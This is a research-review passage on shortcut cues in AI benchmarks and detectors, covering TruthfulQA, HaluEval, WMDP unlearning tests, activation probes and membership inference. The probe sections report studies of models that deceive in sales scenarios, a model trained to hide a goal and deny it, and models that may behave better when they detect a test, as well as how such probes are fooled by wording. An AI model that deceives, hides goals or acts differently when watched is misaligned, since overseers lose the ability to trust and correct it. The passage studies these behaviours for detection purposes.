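*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions cover topics such as health, law and politics, and some people would answer them wrongly because of a false belief. Models originally answered in their own words, but many researchers later used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and several wrong ones.

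*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who did the work with Mark Kurzeja. The tree combines two tricks. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct. For example, one question asks whether water can be turned into wine, and the options are a plain "no", a plain "yes", and two that credit Jesus or miracles. If either of the last two were correct, the plain "yes" would be too, so both are wrong. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, which here is "no".

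Turner worked through 256 questions by hand, on which random guessing would score 22.4%. The 79.6% figure assumes that the tree applies both tricks perfectly, and Turner later noted that a labelling error had probably made the figure slightly too high. When a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, identified which options implied others and which was the odd one out, the tree scored 66.6%.

Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, who helped create the benchmark, worked with James Chua to release a two-choice version in response. It pairs each correct answer with one wrong answer that expresses the misconception, and they tried to match the two in length and format. They wrote that their earlier tests had not shown models exploiting the tricks significantly. In a new comparison, nearly all models did better on the two-choice version. If the extra options in the original had given useful hints, capable models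 should have done better on the original.

That comparison rules out heavy use of the tricks, but not moderate use. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest. It would score 80% with two choices and about 69% on the original. If the tricks raised its accuracy on the guessed questions from 22% to 40%, it would score 76% on the original, still below 80%.

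Later in 2025, Chandak and colleagues reported that a model trained on the answer options alone scored 83% on the two-choice version, where chance is 50%. As on other benchmarks, part of that score may come from general knowledge, since anyone who knows some biology can reject the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach.

### Six surface features

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a baseline with no knowledge of the world for the two-choice version. It is a logistic regression on six features of each answer:

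- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains, such as "not" or "nothing"
- how often it hedges, with words such as "usually" or "might"
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its words are (the number of different words divided by the total)

The dataset has 790 pairs, or 1,580 answers, because 27 of the original questions had no suitable wrong answer. The researchers used a grouped split that kept both answers to a question together. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly and had an AUC of 0.715. When they swapped the labels at random within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497. The accuracy is not comparable with a language model's score on TruthfulQA, because the classifier labels single answers without seeing the question, while the language model reads the question and chooses between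 two answers.

Most of the signal came from negation. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false answers. That yes-or-no feature alone gives an AUC of (1 + 0.25 − 0.06) / 2, or about 0.60. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing both negation features, the opening negation and the count of negation words, lowered the classifier's AUC to 0.592. Removing only the opening negation made almost no difference, because the count contains much the same information. Removing features one at a time can therefore hide an important cue.

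"No" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a truthful reply will probably deny it. Namjoo and colleagues accept this point, but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much through style. Although the point explains where the cue comes from, a model with a habit of denying things could still score well without knowing the facts. More questions with a surprising "yes" as the answer would help to distinguish that habit from knowledge.

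### How Audit-Prune removes leaky pairs

Namjoo and colleagues developed an algorithm called Audit-Prune to clean such datasets. It tries to keep as many pairs as possible while holding the six-feature classifier's AUC at or below a chosen limit, which they set at 0.53 for TruthfulQA. Each pair i gets a score for how strongly it supports the pattern that the classifier relies on:

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δz_if| · s_if

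Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, and Δz_if is the true answer's value for that feature minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. s_if is 1 if this difference has the same sign as the dataset's average difference, and 0 otherwise. If true answers usually have more negations and the weight for negations is 0.8, a pair whose true answer exceeds its false answer by 1.5 standard deviations on that feature gets 1.2 from it, while a pair whose false answer has more negations gets 0.

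The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit the classifier and score every pair.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the classifier, recalculate the scores and the AUC, and repeat until the AUC is within the limit.
4. Go through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC within the limit.

Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored, and the AUC fell to 0.528. When the researchers instead scored the pairs only once, without refitting, and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

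The algorithm used the same AUC to decide when to stop, so the figure of 0.528 is not an independent test. The figure also covers only six features. On SNLI, those features had an AUC of just 0.591, even though the word-based classifier described earlier found strong cues in the hypotheses.

The team scored 14 open models on both versions to check whether the smaller test still ranks them in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so cleaning did not clearly change the ranking more than removing pairs at random would. High correlations are also easier to get when models differ widely in ability, and these ranged from a reduced version of GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

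The cleaning changed the mix of topics. It kept 78 of 100 questions on misconceptions, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 1 of 10 on politics. The correct answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, so Audit-Prune probably removed some questions because a denial was the natural way to answer them correctly. The cleaned test is harder to pass by style alone, but it covers superstitions and politics less well.

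Namjoo and colleagues also tested how these cues affect classifiers trained on TruthfulQA. They made 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that false answers were longer and opened with a negation, while true answers were plain statements. They trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in 26.7% of the reversed pairs after training on the full dataset, and in 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Training on the cleaned dataset significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the reversed pairs, and none changed significantly on 131 naturally written pairs.

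The low score after training on the full dataset is good evidence that the Llama classifier had learned the style of true answers. The score after cleaning, 45.0%, is still below chance, so cleaning may not have completely removed the classifier's reliance on style. However, some of the reversed sentences are strained. An automated check flagged 40 pairs because rewriting seemed to have changed the false claim, but the researchers kept all 40 after checking every pair by hand.

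### Answer length in tests of hallucination

Namjoo and colleagues applied the six features to 13 other benchmarks. Two benchmarks on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model, leaked more than TruthfulQA.

| Benchmark | Answers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 20,000 | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 20,000 | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two-choice | 1,580 | 68.9% | 0.715 |
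| TruthfulQA, cleaned | 952 | 52.2% | 0.528 |

*HaluEval* (2023) generated false answers with ChatGPT and then filtered them to keep difficult ones. In the question-answering part, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. A simple baseline separates the two with an AUC of 0.973, which falls to 0.544 without the features for length and word variety.

Turner and Kurzeja had already found that labeling every HaluEval answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the same task, so it was making little use of answer length. A model that was not trained on HaluEval has no reason to assume that longer answers are false, but a detector trained on it could easily learn to do so. The problem has also spread to HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA.

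Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took more care over length in *MedHallu*. They had a language model write a false answer to each of 10,000 medical questions with known answers, and they report limiting each false answer to within 10% of the true answer's length. But in the audit by Namjoo and colleagues, word count alone had an AUC of 0.710, which would be very unlikely if the pairs were that closely matched. The language model may not have kept to the limit.

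Pandit and colleagues also tried to keep only false answers that fooled at least one of three language models. This filtering makes a test harder for models that have not learned its style, but it does not remove stylistic differences that a classifier can learn from labelled examples.

Length can also leak through the way researchers label answers. Many studies of hallucination detectors compare each answer with a reference, using a measure of word overlap called ROUGE-L, and count it as a hallucination if the overlap is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1:

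F1 = 2 × (1/6) × 1 / (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29

The answer is correct, but the rule labels it a hallucination because it is long. A detector that responds only to length will then seem to detect false statements.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with the judgements of a language model. On one dataset, this lowered the AUC of a detector called eRank from 0.925 to 0.678. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some of the complex detectors. The new labels were not perfect, but in a check of 200 answers they agreed with human judgements much better than the overlap rule did. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it may exaggerate the difference.

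### Hazardous knowledge and the longest answer

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are meant to be harmless themselves, but to test knowledge related to dangerous uses. Researchers often use them to evaluate unlearning, which is training intended to remove knowledge from a model. A low score is then a success. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for instance, measures unlearning on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, as

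effectiveness = 1 − accuracy

Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so a model that guesses should score 25% and give an effectiveness of 0.75. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that had lost all its biology knowledge but still chose the longest answer would give an effectiveness of 0.54, so the safeguard would look weaker than it was.

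To find the affected questions, the team gave three language models only the answer options, without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas random guessing would produce about 20 such questions. The team classed these 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust. The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3, probably had not memorised the answers, because its reported training data ended before the benchmark was released.

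The name "Robust" is slightly overstated, because the filter removed a question only if all three models got it right. Each model could still answer some of the rest. After subtracting the 405 removed questions from each model's total, the models score about 34%, 29% and 27% on the robust subset without seeing the questions.

A later study, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), used a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to filter 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. When shown only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, while GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Legal exams may differ from biology tests, but WMDP-Bio Robust could also contain cues that stronger models can use.

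### Did the safeguard remove knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing documents related to hazardous knowledge before training would keep a model from having that knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with no filter, a weak filter, or a strong filter. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The weak filter did the same in the main phase of training, but in the final phase it used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restored some of them.

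| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on the shortcut questions than on the robust ones. The team selected the shortcut questions by whether other models got them right, so part of this gap may exist because those questions are easier.

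The shortcut questions also seem to require some biology. Choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio needs no knowledge, so if models had relied only on length or style, removing biology documents should have made little difference. But the filters lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 24 and 17 points. Three of the four options may state something false about biology, so a knowledgeable model can sometimes find the correct one without the question. Ovcharov reached a similar conclusion about the legal exam, where simple rules about length and position scored at most 30.1% and Haiku scored 38.3%.

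The main finding of O'Brien and colleagues holds on the robust questions, where the strong filter lowered accuracy by 8.5 points (95% interval about 4 to 13). The two filters removed 46% and 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on all questions, and 47% and 51% on the robust ones. The shortcut questions raised all the scores but had little effect on the estimated benefit of filtering.

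They matter more for the choice between the filters. The strong filter appears slightly better on all questions, and the weak filter slightly better on the robust ones. On the robust questions, the models got 301 and 294 right, a difference of 0.8 points. If their answers are treated as independent, the standard error is

SE = √[(0.347 × 0.653 + 0.339 × 0.661) / 868] ≈ 0.023

The 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to 5.3 points, so the reversal is well within sampling error. A paired test would be more precise because both models answered the same questions. But the seven-question difference would be significant only if there were at most about a dozen questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Such close agreement is implausible for two models that each got about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

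The overall difference of 1.3 points is also within sampling error, with a standard error of about 1.9. (The strong filter's results on the two subsets add up to 500 correct answers, or 39.3%, not the published 39.9%, but this does not change the conclusion.) Only the 7.7-point difference on the shortcut questions exceeds sampling error, with an interval from about 1 to 15. The strong filter's apparent lead therefore comes entirely from the questions least suitable for measuring knowledge.

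A safeguard can also lower a score without removing knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes an unlearning method that uses some WMDP questions to build the safeguard and others to test it. Because the split is random, both groups should contain the same cues. A model that learned to avoid the longest option and chose at random among the other three would score (100 − 46) / 3 = 18% on WMDP-Bio without forgetting anything. A score well below 25% is therefore a reason to check which options the model avoids.

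In one of two further checks, O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each possible answer separately, so they could not compare the options. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the 1,076 questions that suited this format, and the filtered models scored about 25%. This difference supports the claim that filtering kept knowledge out of the models, although the format is harder and may miss some of what a model knows.

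The other check was to train the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text and compare filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a trained model to disrupt its processing of hazardous material. Circuit breaking had produced lower scores than filtering on the robust questions, but its effect faded quickly during the extra training, while the filtered models' scores barely changed. Since the Wikipedia text was not about hazardous biology, circuit breaking had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

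## Do detectors built on model internals beat simple text baselines?

Benchmarks score a language model's answers, but researchers also look inside the model, for example for signs that a prompt is harmful or an answer is a lie. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

As a language model processes a text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. These numbers are called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers, each with 8,192 numbers per token. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one such list, with one weight per number. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its probes needed about a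 millionth of the computation used by language models that did the same job about equally well.

A probe is simple but not transparent. The 5,000th number in an activation has no known meaning, so a specialist can't question its weight the way a doctor can question a model's weight on the drug lisinopril. Activations are also computed from the text, so they can encode its vocabulary, length and format. If the harmful prompts in a dataset tend to begin with "How to", a probe can learn to rely on that phrase. Researchers can measure how well such cues predict the labels by training a second classifier on the same labels using only the text.

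The text-only classifier is often a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts scaled down for words that appear in many of the texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares each probe with the strongest of several baselines, including this one and a rule that always predicts the most common label. It reports the difference in percentage points:

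h_adds = best probe score − best baseline score

The study trained its probes on 784 questions, each represented by 2,048 activation values. With that many values per question, a logistic regression could fit the training labels by chance, so the study first compressed the activations to 16 values per question.

### Probes for harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained each probe on four fifths of the prompts from one harmful and one harmless dataset, and tested it on the rest. The probes were more than 98% accurate for every combination of model and datasets. A naive Bayes classifier using single words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate, mostly above 95%.

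The team then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the 14 probes. All four used Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as their harmless training data.

| Model and harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
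| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Each new dataset contains only one kind of prompt, so a probe that labelled every prompt harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. A badly placed cut-off could explain part of the collapse, but not all of it, because the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 0.4% of the harmful ones in AdvBench.

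Naive Bayes and the probes could use different rules and still get similar scores. As with the fake-news articles, telling the rules apart requires examples on which they give different answers, in this case harmless prompts with harmful-looking wording.

Wang and colleagues made such prompts by having GPT-4o replace only the harmful words, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, such as how to kill a Python process on a computer. These two tests are the main evidence that the probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words.

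Wang and colleagues conclude from a further test that the original phrasing had triggered the false alarms. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This test is less convincing because the probes had also classified most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless, so they might have done the same with almost any text in a new style.

Three of the models could recognise harm when asked directly, classifying at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets. The probes did not learn to use that ability from their training data. It may not have been necessary for high scores, since probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 94% to 98% on the original datasets.

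### Where probes beat word counts

Probes do better in some other studies. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and its first attempts depended too much on particular words, so the team used a word-count classifier to find and remove the worst cases. That classifier was right on 88.9% of the training data, with "crisis" and "emergency" as signs of high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" as signs of low stakes.

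A score of 88.9% is high enough to be a warning sign, but the probe did not depend on those words alone. On six outside datasets, including medical reports and social media posts, its average AUC was about 0.92, far above that of the best word-based classifier. However, Llama-3.3-70B, the model that supplied the activations, was a stronger text-only baseline than word counts. When prompted to classify the text, it had an AUC of 0.929, slightly higher than the probe's.

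*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) compared deception detectors built on activations with ones built on word counts. The researchers put language models in five situations where misleading someone is advantageous, such as selling a used car with hidden defects, but did not tell them to deceive. The models reasoned in writing before they acted. After a given sentence of that reasoning, the researchers generated 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They called a sentence a point of commitment if it raised that share by more than 30 percentage points.

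The researchers then trained classifiers on four situations to predict these points from the reasoning so far, and tested them on the fifth. Across four models, the best TF-IDF classifier had an AUC of 0.544, close to guessing, while classifiers using raw activations scored 0.645 to 0.714. Adding measures of how the model distributes its attention over earlier text raised the best result to 0.755.

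These activations contain useful information that word counts miss, but that information may still be present in the text. When Merrill and Srivastava showed people the reasoning up to just before the point of commitment, a majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases, compared with 78.7% when the next sentence was included. Readers could often recognize the commitment from the words, so a stronger text-only model might detect it too.

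A probe's lead over a text baseline also depends on how much labelled data the baseline gets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes transferred from one language model to another detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.952. A TF-IDF baseline reached 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so the probes' lead shrank from 12 points to 5. On sentiment, the lead was 13 points.

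Differences in wording can also make a probe's failure hard to interpret. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The probes had average AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on test examples of the kind of sycophancy they were trained on.

A Llama probe trained on factual sycophancy, where the model gives in to a false claim, had an AUC of only 0.61 on sycophancy about opinions. Baez and colleagues conclude that this model represents the two kinds differently. They balanced conversation length and controlled for topic and phrasing, but caution that subtle differences between the datasets probably remain, and these could explain part of the drop. Adjusting the activations for one kind of sycophancy had much less effect on the other, which supports their conclusion.

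### Probes for lies

Researchers studying lie detection often make a model lie by telling it to, so the instruction gives away the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from models that played either a helpful assistant or a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the basic version, the system prompt (the opening instructions) alone was enough to label every answer correctly. To remove this cue, the team made a second version in which true and false answers followed the same character prompt, and many published probes failed on it.

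They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so a probe that responds to obedience instead of truth will label the true answer false and the false one true. In the other two tests, the false answer was either the more likely continuation or agreed with a character's private belief. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction, so the earlier failures seem to be due more to the training data than to the method.

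Two other papers found similar problems. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could still distinguish models instructed to lie from models instructed to be honest when the response made no claim that could be true or false. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often raised false alarms on honest sarcasm, role-play as a medieval peasant and translations of a deceptive sentence.

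Sometimes a text-only baseline cannot work. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained one of them to have that goal and deny it, so the same denial was a lie from one model and true from the other. Any classifier limited to the text has an AUC of 0.5 when the two sets of texts are the same. The paper's probe had an AUC of 0.995. It was trained on other falsehoods, nearly all of them recognisable from the conversation, so it could not simply have memorised which model was which.

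That probe is itself a small neural network that combines many layers and tokens, so neither its inputs nor its rule is readable. A much simpler detector did about as well. After a denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

where p is the probability the model gave to each reply. Over eight models with hidden goals, the median AUC was 0.913 for self-report and 0.908 for the probe. The information was therefore missing from the text but available in the model's output probabilities, without any need to examine its activations. A complete comparison needs this second baseline as well as the text-only one.

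### Probes for awareness of being tested

If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave better during the test. Several studies have trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages and taken high accuracy as evidence that the model can tell tests from real use. But benchmark questions also look different from user messages, with lettered options and a fixed layout.

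Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its format. Devbunova first trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from users' opening messages of matched length. A language model then rewrote user messages as benchmark-style questions, and the first lines of dialogues from another benchmark served as test items that look like conversation. Devbunova trained a second probe ("paired" in the table) on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

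| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe had learned to rely on layout rather than style.

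The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because all the conversational test items came from one dataset and all the user messages from another, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. It also classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are evaluation sets. The study had no text-only baseline. A word-count classifier trained on the same four groups would show how much of the paired probe's accuracy could come from the sources' vocabulary.

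*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls the wording more tightly. The researchers trained its probe on 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and tested it on four separate datasets. The prompts in a pair differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use, such as an explicit mention of a benchmark. The matching rules out layout as the cue in training, but a search for words such as "benchmark" might also separate many of the pairs.

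### Membership inference and its faulty tests

Membership inference tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. It typically relies on the model's outputs, because models tend to predict training text better than new text. The simplest method flags any text that the model predicts unusually well, and newer ones adjust for how predictable each text is in general. Researchers use these methods, called attacks, to look for copyrighted books in training data, check whether unlearning worked, and find out whether a benchmark's questions leaked into training.

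In a sound evaluation, researchers split a collection of texts at random, train a model on one part (the members), and test whether the attack can distinguish those texts from the rest (the non-members). A blind baseline, which does not use the model, should then do no better than chance. However, developers of large commercial models often keep their training data secret, and they may not have left out a matching set of texts. Researchers therefore take members from sources that were probably in the training data and try to find similar non-members elsewhere.

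Das and colleagues ran blind baselines on eight datasets built in this way, and the baseline beat the best published attack on each one. All figures are percentages, either AUC or the share of members found at a fixed false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Found at 5% false positives | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| Gutenberg | Found at 1% false positives | 18.8 | 55.1 |
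| LAION-MI | Found at 1% false positives | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Found at 1% false positives | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Found at 1% false positives | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 |

On WikiMIA, the rule based only on dates found 52.3% of members. The 94.7% comes from a word-count classifier, which could also use all other signs of when a page was written.

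Most of the problems come from differences in date between members and non-members. In one of the arXiv datasets, the members were papers from many years, while the non-members were all from March 2023. Das and colleagues predicted membership for any paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later, since such a paper is almost certainly old. This rule found 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

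Narrowing the gap to one month did not completely remove the difference. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and "iccvfinalcopy" comes from the template of a conference with a deadline that month.

Imitating the original collection process can also leave differences between members and non-members. LAION-MI tests models trained on a huge set of images with English captions. Its non-members come from a similar set in other languages, with captions translated into English and images selected so that the two groups looked alike on average. Some members could still be identified by their unusual captions. In some cases, single characters, including two Russian letters, were enough to distinguish these captions from the translated ones.

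Some of the eight baseline wins are weak evidence. On three datasets, the baseline leads by less than one percentage point. On BookMIA, the word-count classifier could learn character names and other habits of particular authors. When the data was split so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, its AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3%, below that of the best attack. The word-based baselines also learned from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks do not use.

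A baseline can cast doubt on a test even when it scores lower than the attack. A blind baseline's AUC of 80% on BookMIA means that the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the model, so an attack's 88% may reflect those differences. The baseline's score does not prove that the attack uses them. Das and colleagues cite more direct evidence from work in which some attacks failed once researchers removed the difference in dates.

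This matters for benchmark contamination checks, because an attack that responds to the age of a text could classify an old benchmark as training data and a new one as not, whatever the model was trained on.

### Counting only the excess over a blind baseline

Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers divided the data at random before training. The Pile, a public collection of text, allows this. When no random division exists, researchers can run the same attack on a model that cannot have seen the data and subtract the result:

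excess = AUC(target model) − AUC(blind model)

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that predict the missing labels in a table without further training. The goal is to determine whether a whole table, such as a bank's customer records, was part of the model's training data.

They queried each model with altered versions of a table and recorded how its predictions changed. In one version, they copied rows into the examples but gave the copies wrong labels. A model that had never seen the table would tend to repeat the wrong labels, while one that had trained on it might still give the right ones. They combined many such measurements into a fingerprint for each table, then trained a classifier to distinguish the fingerprints of tables that were in the model's training data from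 those of tables that weren't.

The blind model was TabPFN-2.5, whose developers trained it only on artificial tables, none of which were in the test. The researchers kept the same tables and membership labels, so any success with this model had to come from differences between the tables.

| Target model | Training data | AUC, target | AUC, blind | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real tables | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 |
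| TabDPT | 123 real tables | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 |
| nanoTabPFN | 690,000 artificial tables | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.042 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Artificial tables, then a few real ones | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 |

TabDPT scored 0.695, but most of its advantage over chance also appears with the blind model, which never saw the tables. Without that comparison, the score would look like a moderate leak of information about TabDPT's training data. The remaining excess of 0.084 is uncertain because it depends on the classifier that compares the fingerprints. With logistic regression, it was −0.011. For SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the excess was at least 0.258 with all three classifiers.

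TabPFN-2.5 is itself a large neural network, so it is not a transparent baseline. Its score of 0.689 shows that members and non-members differ, but not how. TabPFN-2.5 may also respond less strongly to those differences than the target model does, in which case some of the excess would be unrelated to membership.

Subtracting the blind model's score can also exaggerate the evidence. Wahdany and colleagues also tested an outside auditor who knows only of tables that were not in the training data. For SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the AUC was 0.652 with the target and 0.442 with the blind model, an excess of 0.210. Only 0.152 of that is the target's margin above chance. The other 0.058 comes from the blind model scoring below 0.5, so 0.152 is the safer estimate.

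## When do transparent baselines miss a problem or raise a false alarm?

A baseline that sees only part of each item can score at chance on a dataset that a larger model could solve with a trivial trick. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with an altered version of SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. They added a meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

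| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

In the extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. Every row and column contains each label once, so a model given only one code word is right a third of the time, while a model given both can always be right without understanding any language. Each code word alone carries 0 bits of usable information about the label, and the pair carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

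Separate baselines on the premises and the hypotheses would miss this cue. A logistic regression on both code words would also miss it, unless it had a feature for each combination, as in the two-pixel example.

SNLI itself contains a weaker cue of this kind. A BERT model that read only the hypotheses was right on 70.1% of the test examples. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one example it had got wrong, the hypothesis says a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". Similar training examples included children smiling at a camera, and with the noun, the model correctly chose contradiction. Feng and colleagues consider the extra word useless to a human reader. That is debatable here, since people tend to smile at cameras, but the word alone does not establish that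 this boy was smiling.

The same limit applies to benchmarks with images. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their text-only stress test cannot detect a shortcut that involves the image.

### Baselines with and without the leaked column

In tabular data, a baseline's usefulness depends on whether it receives the leaked column. Suppose a black box trained with a column that staff filled in after the outcome has an AUC of 0.93. A logistic regression scores 0.75 without that column and 0.92 with it.

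Researchers who run only the baseline without the column see a gap of 0.18, which could also come from real structure. If they run only the one with the column, they see a gap of 0.01 and may conclude that the data are clean. The difference of 0.17 between the two baselines points to the column. Fitting the baseline both ways takes little work, but someone has to suspect the column first.

### Above-chance scores with harmless causes

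A score above chance does not always mean that a model has found a cue. When Ovcharov hid the questions in the filtered Ukrainian judges' exam, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. But it chose the first option 92% of the time, and the first option was correct in 29% of the questions. The score to expect from such a habit is

expected score = Σⱼ qⱼ kⱼ

where qⱼ is the share of the model's answers in position j, and kⱼ is the share of correct answers in that position. For Llama this gives 28.7%, so only half a point remains to explain. For GPT-5.6, which chose the four positions about equally often, the expected score is 25.0% and the actual score was 51.5%.

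Random splits can also exaggerate a shortcut, as they did for Brown and colleagues' random forest on VSI-Bench. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold nearly halved the forest's advantage over always giving the most frequent answer, from 9.0 points to 4.8. Most of the drop came from questions about the order in which objects appear, where the answer to one question can help with another about the same video. A model under evaluation is not given those answers. On CV-Bench, grouping by image lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of split.

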